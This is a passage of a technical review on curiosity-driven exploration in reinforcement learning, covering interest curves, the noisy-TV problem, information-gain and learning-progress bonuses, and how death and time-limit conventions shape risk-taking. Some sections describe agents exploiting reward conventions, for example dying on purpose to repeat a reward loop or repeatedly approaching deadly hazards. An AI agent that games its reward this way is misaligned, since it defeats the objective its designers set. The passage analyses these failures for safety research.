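In *Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds*, Merrick (2008) describes characters of this type that receive no task reward. To teach a guard to patrol with ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer has to know the map and assign a reward to each place on the route. A guard that seeks interesting places could find its own route and change it when players start gathering somewhere else. In *Curious Characters for Multiuser Games*, Merrick and Maher (2009) add that characters with the same design can develop different behaviours because they have different experiences.

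These characters also measure novelty differently from Saunders and Gero's agents. They store past events in a self-organising map but add *habituation*, the fading of a response to something that keeps happening. An event becomes less novel each time it recurs and slowly regains its novelty while it is absent. The measure therefore covers all three of Berlyne's criteria, because it depends on how often an event has happened, how recently it happened, and how closely it resembles past events.

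*A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) applied habituation to a Lego robot. The robot sorts its sensor readings into groups and starts a new group when a reading differs too much from the existing groups. Each group has its own novelty, which starts high. The robot chooses its actions greedily, never at random, so its motivation alone determines what it explores.

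The robot's interest is lowest for very familiar things, so its strongest aversion is to boredom. This is the reverse of neophobia. The robot has more reason to leave a safe, familiar room than to avoid a strange one.

The curve may not be the best choice even for lively characters. Merrick's 2008 paper found that characters seeking competence adapted better in simulated game scenarios than those seeking novelty or interest. The paper measured adaptability by the variety and complexity of the behaviours the characters learned, so the result is not evidence about safety.

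### The curve as a safety device

Suppose a household robot uses the curve with a punishment ceiling of 1.5. A balloon drifts into the hall, and the robot has never seen anything like it. The balloon's novelty is 1, so the robot's interest in it is −0.43. The top of the stairs, which the robot passes every day, has a novelty of 0.1 and an interest of 0.12. The robot therefore prefers the edge of the stairs to the balloon. The curve penalises high novelty whether or not there is any danger, so it keeps the robot away from a harmless balloon but not from the stairs.

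Interest may also act too late because, like an exploration bonus, it reaches the agent only after the agent has acted. In the door example, an agent that opens the door is punished for the strangeness of the new room only once it is inside. The punishment could deter the agent only if it predicted the novelty beforehand, perhaps from the look of the door.

Even a correct prediction would make little difference. Suppose the agent knows the probability p of a trap and adds a single penalty of 0.43 for the strange room to its ordinary rewards. It would then stop opening the door when p reaches about 0.48, instead of 0.5. A larger penalty would deter it more, but the penalty is the same whether the room is good or a trap.

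A room's novelty also fades as the agent spends time there. Suppose interest is the agent's only reward, and a new room loses 0.1 of its novelty at each step until none is left. The agent's interest is negative for the first three steps, and then the agent passes through the most rewarding part of the curve. At a discount factor of 0.9, entering the room and staying there is worth about 1.03, while staying in a fully familiar room is worth about 0.46, so an agent with foresight will enter despite the initial punishment. At a discount factor of 0.5, entering is worth about −0.52 and the agent stays out. Giving more weight to the future therefore makes this agent bolder, although it made the robot in the delivery example more careful.

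A dangerous object loses its novelty just as a safe one does. If the robot sees a hot stove every day and nothing bad happens, the stove's novelty will eventually fall to the level the robot finds most attractive. The curve only delays the robot's approach. The delay would be useful if the robot spent it learning whether stoves are harmful, but the robot would need some way of representing harm.

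Curiosity can also protect a robot by reducing the number of risky trials. Wu describes a robot by Uğur and colleagues that had to learn by physically interacting with its surroundings. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have needed so many interactions that the robot would eventually be damaged. The researchers used curiosity to pick out the cases the robot was least sure how to classify, and the robot learned only from those. Needing fewer trials made the robot safer, even though it had no aversion to novelty.

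### Is the punishment a danger term?

The punishment sigmoid is not a danger term in the sense used here, because its only input is novelty.

A more generous interpretation of the punishment formula is that harm carries a penalty of 1.5 and the rest of the formula gives the probability of harm. The agent then behaves as if it believed that something with a novelty of 0.4 has a 5% chance of being harmful, rising to 50% at 0.7 and 95% at 1. An animal with these beliefs might do well in a place where most strange things are dangerous.

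But the curve acts like a pessimistic prior that experience can never update. After meeting a thousand harmless new objects, the agent would still treat the next completely new object as 95% likely to hurt it. And if a familiar stove burned it badly, its interest in the stove would still be 0.05. To learn from the burn, the agent would need another signal, such as a negative task reward.

The punishment has two of the features people want from a danger term. It is in place before any experience, and it can lower the agent's reward by more than the future reward the agent would miss. But it lacks a separate forecast of harm. The learning algorithm receives only the difference between the two sigmoids, so with equal ceilings it gets 0.05 for both a blank wall and something utterly strange. The agent therefore can't tell whether it is bored or whether attraction and aversion have cancelled out.

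### Deriving the curve from what is useful to learn

Saunders's formula produces an upside-down U because he chose two sigmoids that have that effect. Other researchers derive a similar pattern from what an agent can gain by learning, without needing to punish novelty. Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer, in *Motivated Cognition*, propose that curiosity leads agents towards whatever they are currently learning most about and away from what is random. Wu describes an earlier version by Storck and colleagues, who rewarded an agent according to how much each observation changed its beliefs. This reward is small for things the agent already knows well and for things it can't learn.

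In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths work out when a curious agent should prefer moderate novelty and when it should prefer the completely new. They imagine an agent that will later meet some of the things it can study now and earn a reward for each correct response. Since the agent can't study everything, it should study whatever will increase its future reward fastest.

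Suppose the agent has met a thing h times. Dubey and Griffiths assume that its chance of knowing the right response is

c = 1 − e^(−γh)

where γ is how easy the thing is to learn (here it has nothing to do with discounting). The value of the agent's knowledge is the sum of pc over everything it might meet, where p is the probability of meeting each thing later. The benefit of a little more study is the rate at which this sum grows with h:

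curiosity = pγe^(−γh)

The shape of the curve depends on p. If past experience doesn't help predict what the agent will meet later, p is the same for everything and curiosity is highest for things the agent has never met. With γ = 0.5, ignoring the constant p, curiosity is 0.50 after no encounters, 0.18 after two and 0.02 after six. The agent then behaves much like one with a count-based bonus.

If the agent is most likely to meet again the things it has met most often, p is proportional to h. Curiosity is then proportional to γhe^(−γh), which is 0 after no encounters, 0.37 after two and 0.15 after six. The agent prefers moderately familiar things because it is unlikely to meet unfamiliar ones again and already knows the most familiar ones well.

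Dubey and Griffiths illustrate this with a person in San Francisco who normally cares more about the local weather than the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If that person is about to move to Kakamega for work, its weather becomes more interesting. The town is just as unfamiliar as before, but information about it is now more likely to be useful.

The researchers tested the theory on paid online participants. In the first experiment, people rated how curious they were about the answers to 40 trivia questions and how confident they were that they knew them. They could then reveal any of the answers, waiting an extra ten seconds for each, before taking a paid quiz on ten of the questions. The researchers told one group that questions they had felt confident about were more likely to be on the quiz, and the other group that the questions would be picked at random.

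The results for 253 participants matched the predictions. In the initial ratings, both groups were most curious about questions they were moderately confident of answering, although the fitted curve explained little of the variation (r = 0.2). When the quiz favoured confident questions, people were still most likely to reveal answers they were moderately confident of knowing, by about 15 percentage points on the fitted curve over answers they were sure they did or didn't know. When the quiz was random, the upside-down U disappeared and people were most likely to reveal the answers they were least confident of knowing. The fitted probability of revealing an answer fell by about 27 percentage points between no confidence and full confidence.

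The second experiment, with 209 participants, varied how hard things were to learn. People had to discover sequences of one, three or six key presses to win an easy, medium or hard game. They had 30 practice guesses to divide among the games before a bonus round on one of them:

- After four introductory guesses at each game, with every game equally likely in the bonus round, they spent most practice guesses on the medium game.
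- With eight introductory guesses at each game, they spent most on the hard game.
- With four introductory guesses but an 80% chance that the hard game would appear in the bonus round, they again spent most on the hard game.

Both experiments paid people for what they learned, so the choices may show sensible preparation for a test as much as curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths accept this because they define curiosity as information-seeking, whatever the motive. But the payment makes the choices weaker evidence about animals exploring without a reward.

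The derived curve can't replace Saunders's as a source of caution, because the formula pγe^(−γh) is never negative. An agent that follows it may ignore a strange thing but has no reason to keep away from it, and will go right up to it if it is on the way to food. The theory also leaves out danger, since a wrong response merely earns nothing and no choice affects what the agent can do later.

People preferred moderate novelty even in trivia experiments where nothing could hurt them. This preference is therefore poor evidence that an animal has a built-in aversion to very new things. The animal may prefer moderate novelty because it doesn't expect to meet very strange things again.

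## Telling ignorance from noise: the television problem

The people in Dubey and Griffiths's experiments spent their effort on things they could learn and expected to use. Many artificial agents follow a cruder rule and seek out whatever they predict badly, even when the outcome is random and there is nothing to learn. The standard example is a television that shows random pictures, which an agent rewarded for its prediction errors may keep watching. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

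### The television experiment

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this thought experiment in a simulated 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal. It sees the maze as images and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With an added bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

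The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after training for long enough. The agent could walk away from the television at any time, so it wasn't a trap in the usual sense.

Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels and the agent has watched it long enough to know the odds exactly. One way to measure surprise is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to what happened, so each new channel gives −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A corridor that always looks the same gives 0 bits once the agent knows it. If surprise is the reward and the discount factor is 0.9, pressing the button forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The television stays attractive because more experience doesn't reduce that value.

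Burda and colleagues' agents predicted a short list of features of each image instead of the raw pixels. One set of features came from a network trained to infer which action the agent had taken between two images. In principle, these features should leave out anything the agent can't influence, such as leaves blowing in the wind. The television slowed these agents too, probably because their own actions changed the channel.

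Burda and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise without randomness, when an agent keeps failing to predict something because its model is too simple or because it can't see everything it needs to make the prediction. They did not notice the problem in their experiments on games, so they designed the maze to show it.

### Splitting the variance

An agent can separate ignorance from noise if it keeps several models of its environment, all consistent with its experience so far. The variance of its overall prediction then has two parts:

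total variance = variance of the models' means + average of the models' own variances

The variance of the models' means measures how much their predictions differ. This uncertainty is epistemic because more data could resolve it. The average of the models' own variances is aleatoric, since it would remain even if the agent knew which model was right.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely models of the reward from pulling a lever. One predicts a mean reward of 0 and the other a mean of 4, both with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 2 and each model's mean is 2 away from it, so the variance of the means is 2² = 4. Adding the models' variance of 1 gives a total of 5, of which 4 is epistemic. The agent can probably learn which model is right from a few pulls.

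Now suppose both models predict a mean of 2 with a variance of 5. The total variance is again 5, but none of it is epistemic, and pulling the lever will not help the agent choose between the models. A bonus based on total variance would be the same for both levers.

A similar split works for outcomes that aren't numbers, such as pictures. It uses *entropy*, the average surprise of a prediction in bits, and the epistemic part is the expected *information gain*:

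information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the models' predictions

In the door example with p = 0.5, one model assigns probability 1 to a good room and the other assigns probability 1 to a trap. Their average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0. Opening the door therefore gives 1 bit of information. For a fair coin, both models predict 50/50, so a toss gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For a bent coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, the average prediction is again 50/50, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so a toss gives about 0.53 bits.

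This calculation depends on the quality of the models. If all of them are too simple to represent a regular pattern, they will all treat the pattern as noise, and the agent will stop exploring something it could have learned with a better model.

### Disagreement between networks

A common way to get several models is to train an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to disagree where they have little data. After enough training on a television's pictures, the networks should all predict the same odds, so a bonus for disagreement disappears even though each picture is still unpredictable.

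*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) shows that if the ensemble represents the agent's beliefs, the disagreement between the networks' predicted distributions equals the expected information gain. It also proves that information gain shrinks to zero as the agent collects data, provided that the agent's prior does not rule out the true model and the data can distinguish that model from the alternatives. Prediction error, by contrast, can stay high forever because of randomness.

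The agent can also calculate expected information gain before acting, which it can't do with an ordinary prediction-error bonus. Caron and colleagues' agent uses its ensemble to simulate ten action sequences, each 100 steps long, and includes the expected information gain in the simulated rewards.

They tested this on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up the speed to climb out. They added noise to the car's movement, with stronger noise at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. With a bonus for information gain, the agent solved the task in 18 of 20 runs within 1,000 steps. With a bonus for the entropy of its predictions, which includes noise, it succeeded in 8 of 20.

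When the noise was the same everywhere, the scores were 17 and 10. Uniform noise can't draw the car towards any particular place, so attraction to noisy places can't explain the whole difference. Planning also mattered, since agents that received either bonus only after acting never solved the task with uniform noise.

### Learning progress

Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer's proposal that curiosity follows learning suggests a different solution, which is to reward an agent for getting better at predicting. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). It uses two networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is

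expected log error before the update − log error now

If the error in a new corridor falls from 4 to 2, the bonus is log 4 − log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the error in front of the television averages 5 both before and after the update, the bonus averages about 0. A single bonus can be negative by chance, for example when a picture is unusually hard to predict, but this does not indicate harm.

Hou and colleagues use the expected error instead of storing the old network and comparing its error directly with the new one's, because they show that the direct comparison can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the LPM bonus is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero when the agent has learned nothing. They call the bonus a monotone indicator of information gain, although a lower bound alone doesn't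 guarantee that the bonus rises whenever the information gain does.

The simplest test of LPM used images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's bonus for both fell to nearly zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from its prediction error took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits for part of that time.

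Hou and colleagues also used Mountain Car, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The control works like a television remote. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measured how many the agent visited, averaged over five runs:

| Source of the bonus | Regions visited without the remote | Regions visited with the remote |
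|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The prediction-error agent explored very well until it could control a source of noise. Ensemble disagreement was the best method without the remote and only slightly behind LPM with it. LPM's results with the remote varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points, so its lead is weak evidence that LPM is better.

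The results in harder environments were similar. In a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions, while another method was slightly ahead in the version without noise. In the Atari game Space Invaders, when idle actions brought up random pictures, LPM's score dropped by 3.9%, while the method with the best score in the ordinary game lost all its points.

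### A bonus for ignorance and a penalty for noise

An agent that cares only about information gain has no reason to watch a television it understands, but it also has no reason to turn away. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, give it one. The reward they proposed in July 2026, called PRIME, aims to maximise

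information gain − λ × average entropy of the models' predictions

where λ sets how much the agent dislikes noise. While the agent has much to learn, the information term dominates and it explores. Once it has learned what it can, only the penalty remains, so it prefers actions with predictable results.

The working version replaces both terms with estimates. Furutanpey and Dustdar had intended to measure ignorance by the disagreement between several networks that estimate future return, but the networks learned from shared targets and became almost identical, with a variance of around one ten-millionth. The agent therefore counts its visits instead and receives a bonus that eventually falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of visits. The failure matters for safety because networks can agree for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of their estimates.

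The penalty depends on the variance of an action's outcomes. Another rule, the *gate*, reduces the penalty when unfamiliar states lie just ahead. Without the gate, an agent might not cross a noisy area even when there is something worth learning on the other side.

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME in two small grid worlds, with no reward for the task. In one, the agent could catch butterflies that moved at random, and in the other, it could find the exit of a fixed maze. Over 15 runs, PRIME averaged 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.29 for an agent that moved at random, and at its best it found the exit in 79% of episodes. An agent that avoided surprises caught 2.71 butterflies but almost never found the exit. An agent that sought ensemble disagreement reliably found the exit at its best but caught only 1.72 butterflies.

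These results do not show that an agent needs the noise penalty. Random network distillation, which has no such penalty, caught 3.26 butterflies and found the exit in every episode at its best. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected it to do well because the noise in both grids is nearly uniform.

PRIME's success with the butterflies also came largely from seeking novelty. Its count included the number of butterflies left, so each catch led to states it hadn't visited. The gate cancelled the noise penalty in 70% of the training batches. Near the end of training in the maze, PRIME found the exit in only 4% of episodes because it gained nothing from reaching a familiar exit. The other agents without a task reward also sought the exit less as it became familiar.

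### When the most rewarding policy is not the most informative

An agent that perfectly separates ignorance from noise can still explore badly. Viteri and colleagues study this with the alarm machine from the first section. The agent must choose at the start between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Either way, the agent will hear the alarm if it ever rings.

They count one policy as at least as informative as another if its records would let somebody simulate the other's records with the right probabilities in every possible world. An agent that inspects can simulate playing, because it knows the rule behind the random digits and colours and hears the same alarm. But an agent that plays can't simulate the inspection. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later, so in the worst case a guess about the inspection result is wrong half the time. Inspecting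 is therefore strictly more informative.

*Empowerment* rewards an agent for being able to influence its future observations. Like the count and surprise bonuses, it favours playing. The agent's buttons determine which digit an active display shows, so empowerment is 1 bit at each display step. Inspection switches the display off permanently, which reduces empowerment to zero. Every policy that maximises average empowerment therefore skips the inspection.

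An agent that maximises information gain does better. It will inspect if it uses any discount factor below 1 or counts information over a fixed number of steps. If it adds up undiscounted information forever, inspecting and not inspecting both give an average total of 2 bits. An agent that skips the inspection gets its information later, by listening, but the total ignores the delay. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer inspecting, even though listening alone can never make it sure that a silent alarm won't ring.

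Other measures of learning can give the less informative choice a higher score. Suppose an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain correctly scores these choices as 4 and 3 bits. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the probabilities that the agent assigns to the 16 possible worlds, learning all four bits at once gives a reward of 1.875. Learning a single bit rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of each of the others, for a total change of 1. Learning three bits in turn therefore gives a larger reward of 3, because the changes add up over three updates.

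Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior gives each some probability, a more informative policy always has a higher total undiscounted information gain. This result covers the door example. The agent still may not be able to learn everything, because an early choice may close off some of the evidence. In one of their examples, the first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other impossible to learn. All of these results concern policies that maximise a reward exactly, and a real algorithm may not find such policies.

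### What the separation does for safety

Separating ignorance from noise stops an agent from wasting time on a television, but does much less to protect the agent from harm. The table below gives scores in bits for five situations. The television has eight equally likely channels, the door has p = 0.5, and the delivery robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed on the crowded street. The last column uses PRIME's ideal formula with λ = 0.5.

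| Situation | Surprise | Information gain | Information gain minus half the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A familiar television | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| The unopened door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A crowded street with known risks | 0.08 | 0 | −0.04 |
| A cliff edge that the agent knows is fatal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The door has the highest information gain, although half of such doors lead to a trap. The cliff has the same scores as the wall because the agent knows exactly what would happen in both places. The noise penalty makes the harmless television more than 35 times as unattractive as a street where a crowd might destroy the robot.

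A bonus for information can make an agent take risks that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the agent cannot look behind the door before opening it, and p is 0.6. Opening the door is worth 20 × 0.4 = 8 on average, so an agent that cares only about ordinary reward stays in its room and earns 10. Opening the door also provides about 0.97 bits of information. If the agent values each bit at 3, opening is worth about 10.9, so the agent opens the door.

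Information gain also does not depend on which answer is dangerous. The door offers about 0.47 bits whether p is 0.9 or 0.1, so an agent that seeks only information is equally interested in a door that is probably deadly and one that is probably safe. Looking behind the door and opening it reveal the same thing, so the agent is indifferent between them unless the ordinary reward gives it a reason to look first.

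Once the agent knows that a door hides a trap, the bonus for entering is zero. This is better than a bonus that keeps rewarding the agent for noise. But avoiding the trap still depends on the reward the agent expects to lose there. An agent driven purely by curiosity could not tell the trap from a safe room where it has nothing left to learn.

The noise penalty discourages gambling, and Furutanpey and Dustdar note that it suits a risk-averse agent. They also acknowledge that it conflicts with maximising average reward when good options have variable results. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2.6 with equal odds. The second averages 1.3, but its 1 bit of noise incurs a penalty of 0.5, so an agent that adds the ideal PRIME reward to the lever's reward chooses the first and forgoes an average of 0.3 per pull. The penalty would be the same for any other fair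 coin toss, however much or little depended on the result.

Hou and colleagues tested LPM in a grid world called Lava Crossing, where the agent must explore to find a goal and dies if it steps into lava. LPM and an ordinary prediction-error bonus had similar success rates, and both did much better than the other methods. The lava does not move, so LPM's resistance to noise would not be expected to help. The test used only five runs and measured how often agents reached the goal, so it provides little evidence about how often they died while learning.

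Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is more useful for safety when the agent forecasts reward instead of pictures. Suppose one door leads to either a room worth 20 or a trap worth 0, with equal odds. The result is already fixed, but the agent doesn't know it. Behind a second door, a fair coin toss after the agent enters decides between the same two results. Both doors have a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, so a risk measure such as CVaR would score them the same if the agent had to choose immediately. But looking first could help the agent avoid the trap behind the first door, because all of that door's variance is epistemic. Looking would only waste a step at the second door, where the variance is all aleatoric and the agent has to decide whether to take the gamble.

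## What death and resets mean to curious agents

Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent loses if the gamble fails. In many reinforcement-learning experiments, the researcher sets that loss, sometimes unintentionally, by choosing what happens to the reward after the agent dies.

### The price of death

Suppose a curious agent earns a bonus of 0.1 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.99. If it lives forever, its discounted bonuses add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If death ends the episode and the agent counts no reward afterwards, it loses up to 10 by dying, so it will be careful even though its reward contains no penalty for death.

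If every step instead gives a reward of −0.1, as it might when the designer wants a robot to finish quickly, living forever is worth −10. The agent can then increase its return by up to 10 by dying early, so it has a reason to seek the hazard that the first agent avoided.

The agent can also keep counting reward after a reset. Suppose it dies, restarts, and spends 50 steps in familiar territory at a bonus of 0.01 before it regains its place and its bonus of 0.1. It loses 0.09 on each of those steps, so death costs

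0.09 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 3.6

Death now returns the agent to the start, which is sometimes worth the long walk back. In a dead end where the bonus has permanently faded to 0.01, staying is worth 1 and restarting is worth about 6.4, so the agent does better by dying.

### Curiosity without an end-of-episode signal

Burda and colleagues used this last convention in the large-scale study that included the television maze. They trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as the only reward, and removed the end-of-episode signal.

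They did this because the signal can reveal the task. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks and loses a life by missing it. An agent that receives 1 for every step it is alive and 0 on death can score well without any reward for breaking bricks, because longer games bring more points. A curiosity bonus is never negative, so it would also reward staying alive, and a good score would not show that curiosity had helped.

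The agents still avoided dying because death took them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball breaks them, and a new game brings back the uniform wall. The agents beat random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented images, but did worse than random play in a few.

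This caution depends on the start being familiar. Early in training, the start is as new to the agent as anywhere else, so the agent loses very little by dying. If each new game began somewhere unfamiliar, the agent might even benefit from dying.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, applied one rule about death to curiosity and another to the game's points.

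Their bonus comes from the pair of networks described in the first section. For a screen image x, the bonus is the squared distance between the fixed target network's list of numbers, f(x), and the predictor network's attempt to reproduce it, f̂(x):

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the target gives (0.3, 0.8) for a new room and the predictor gives (0.1, 0.4). The bonus is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. After more training on images of the room, the predictor might give (0.28, 0.77), and the bonus would fall to about 0.001.

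The target always gives the same list for the same image, so the predictor does not have to predict a random outcome. A rival agent, which earned its bonus by predicting features of the next screen, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers had set the game to repeat actions at random, so the agent could never predict with certainty whether its next step would take it into the other room.

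*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two weaknesses in random network distillation. The random network needs a suitable initialisation, and the bonus disappears as the predictor adapts, which the paper attributes to the predictor learning to generalise. Any caution that depends on the bonus would fade with it.

### Two rules about death in one agent

The agent learns two value estimates and adds them together:

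V = V_E + V_I

V_E estimates the return from the game's points up to game over, while V_I estimates the return from novelty, which continues into the next game.

Burda and colleagues explain the second choice with a player called Alice, who is trying a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If her future reward fell to zero at game over, she might be too cautious to try. But she really loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar part, as in the sum that gave 3.6.

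They kept the usual rule for points, which stops counting future rewards at game over, because an agent could otherwise collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Suppose a key is worth 1 and the agent can collect one every 50 steps by dying after each. If the count continues past game over, this loop is worth about 19.5 at a discount factor of 0.999, which they used for points in most experiments. If the count stops at game over, the first key is worth about 0.95 and dying adds nothing.

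The experiments support the more lenient rule, which counts novelty across games, at least for exploration. Among agents not rewarded for points, those using this rule found more rooms, and in one run the agent found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. When agents were also rewarded for points, the lenient rule still increased the number of rooms found, but average scores were similar.

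### Scores, and playing with skulls

The first level is full of death traps. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that to pass it, the agent must visit at least 15 rooms, collect at least three of the four keys, and save two of them until near the end.

Random network distillation averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge. PPO, the standard learning algorithm it was built on, averaged 2,497 without the exploration bonus, and humans averaged 4,753. The best run scored 17,500, visited all 24 rooms and passed the level once. But the agent rarely saved its keys for later, because opening a door early earned points immediately. In Pitfall!, another Atari game with rare rewards, it found no positive rewards.

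Once the agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they also often kept interacting with things that could kill them. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agents have seen few of them.

The rules about death may have contributed. Losing one life did not end the episode, and an agent that expects no more points has a V_E near zero, so it loses few expected points even when the game ends. The bonus can also rise at the moment of harm. In one recorded episode, several of its spikes came when the agent lost a life. Nobody varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which of them mattered. In the same game, *TopoExplore* (2026) instead ends the episode as soon as the agent loses a life.

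Newer methods have beaten the 2018 scores. Hou and colleagues report that their learning-progress bonus led to progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, claim the best results by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture among methods that use no game-specific knowledge.

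In their method, death sets the search back even less. Many copies of the game run in parallel, each taking random actions for a few steps at a time. The program replaces dead copies with clones of the most successful survivor, breaking ties in score by choosing the state with the largest random-network error. If every copy dies, the program returns them all to earlier saved states. A second stage trains a policy on the successful routes. Only the search needs saved states, but Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that resetting to them is often impractical for physical machines.

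### When the clock looks like death

Many training runs also reset the agent after a fixed number of steps so that it meets a wider range of situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that programs commonly treat this timeout as a real ending, so the agent learns that no reward follows.

An agent loses less by dying if its future reward stops at a time limit. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent with ten steps left loses at most about 0.96 by dying, instead of up to 10 with no limit. If the agent can't observe how much time is left, it gets conflicting value targets for states that look identical and learns a value in between.

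If the time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues include the remaining time in the agent's observation. If the limit exists only for training, they bootstrap from the last state's estimated value, so that only a real ending is given a value of zero.

In one of their examples, the agent can stay in a safe state for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. It can't leave the trap, and it gets a reward of −1 for each further step there. An agent that knows how much time is left learns to wait and jump at the last moment, which earns 1. If the run continued indefinitely after the jump, the same move would be worth 1 − 99 = −98 at a discount factor of 0.99.

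Having little time left can also make an ordinary risk more attractive. In another example, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars can wait, with a 50% chance of moving forward one place, or overtake, with an 80% chance of moving forward and a 10% chance of a crash. If the exit is one place away and only one step remains, overtaking is the better choice. With plenty of time, waiting is better because it is nearly certain to succeed. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust its risks this way.

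The two remedies produced different behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. The agent that could observe the time remaining learned to dive forward just before the episode ended. The agent that bootstrapped at timeouts learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training episodes lasted only 200.

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends tuning the time limit because the limit strongly affects how often an agent reaches its goal, and therefore how well it learns. If the program treats timeouts as deaths, tuning the limit will also change the agent's attitude to risk.

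### Survival bias in imitation learning

The sign of the reward can matter even when the reward is learned rather than written by hand. In *imitation learning*, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. One family of methods trains a network called a discriminator to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert, and gives the agent a higher reward for actions with a higher D.

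Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that common reward formulas build in an attitude to death. These methods usually give the agent zero reward after an episode ends. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every action, and the discount factor is 0.99:

- The formula −log(1 − D) is never negative. It gives about 0.69 per step, so dying costs the agent up to 69.
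- The formula log D is never positive. It gives about −0.69 per step, so dying saves the agent up to 69.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. But a discriminator can easily tell a beginner from an expert, so early rewards are mostly negative and agents often learn to end the episode.

The researchers tested the first formula on Hopper with the discriminator fixed at 0.5, which gave the agent no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. Some of what looks like successful imitation may therefore come from a reward for staying alive.

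Even with 600 demonstrations, the same formula failed completely on a robot-arm task that the expert completed quickly. Finishing the task would have ended the agent's reward, so the agent had an incentive to stay near the states the expert had visited.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, using the discriminator to estimate whether the expert would have ended up there, as it does for any other state. If that final state also earned 0.69 per step, the agent would lose no reward by dying. With this correction, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm task from the same kind of demonstrations. The learned reward is a little like a danger term because it gives endings their own value, but it can make an ending attractive as well as unattractive, and it requires an expert to copy.

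### Learning to get back

A physical robot has to pay for its resets, usually in somebody's time. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a robot to reset itself and to stop before it does something it can't undo. It learns a forward policy for the task and a reset policy for getting back to the start:

1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. The agent looks up the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the reset policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this is the estimated probability of getting back.
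3. If the value is below a threshold, Q_min, the agent abandons the attempt and the reset policy takes over. Otherwise, it takes the action.
4. When the attempt ends, the reset policy tries to return to the start.
5. If the reset policy fails N times in a row, the agent asks for a *hard reset*, in which a person or the simulator puts it back.

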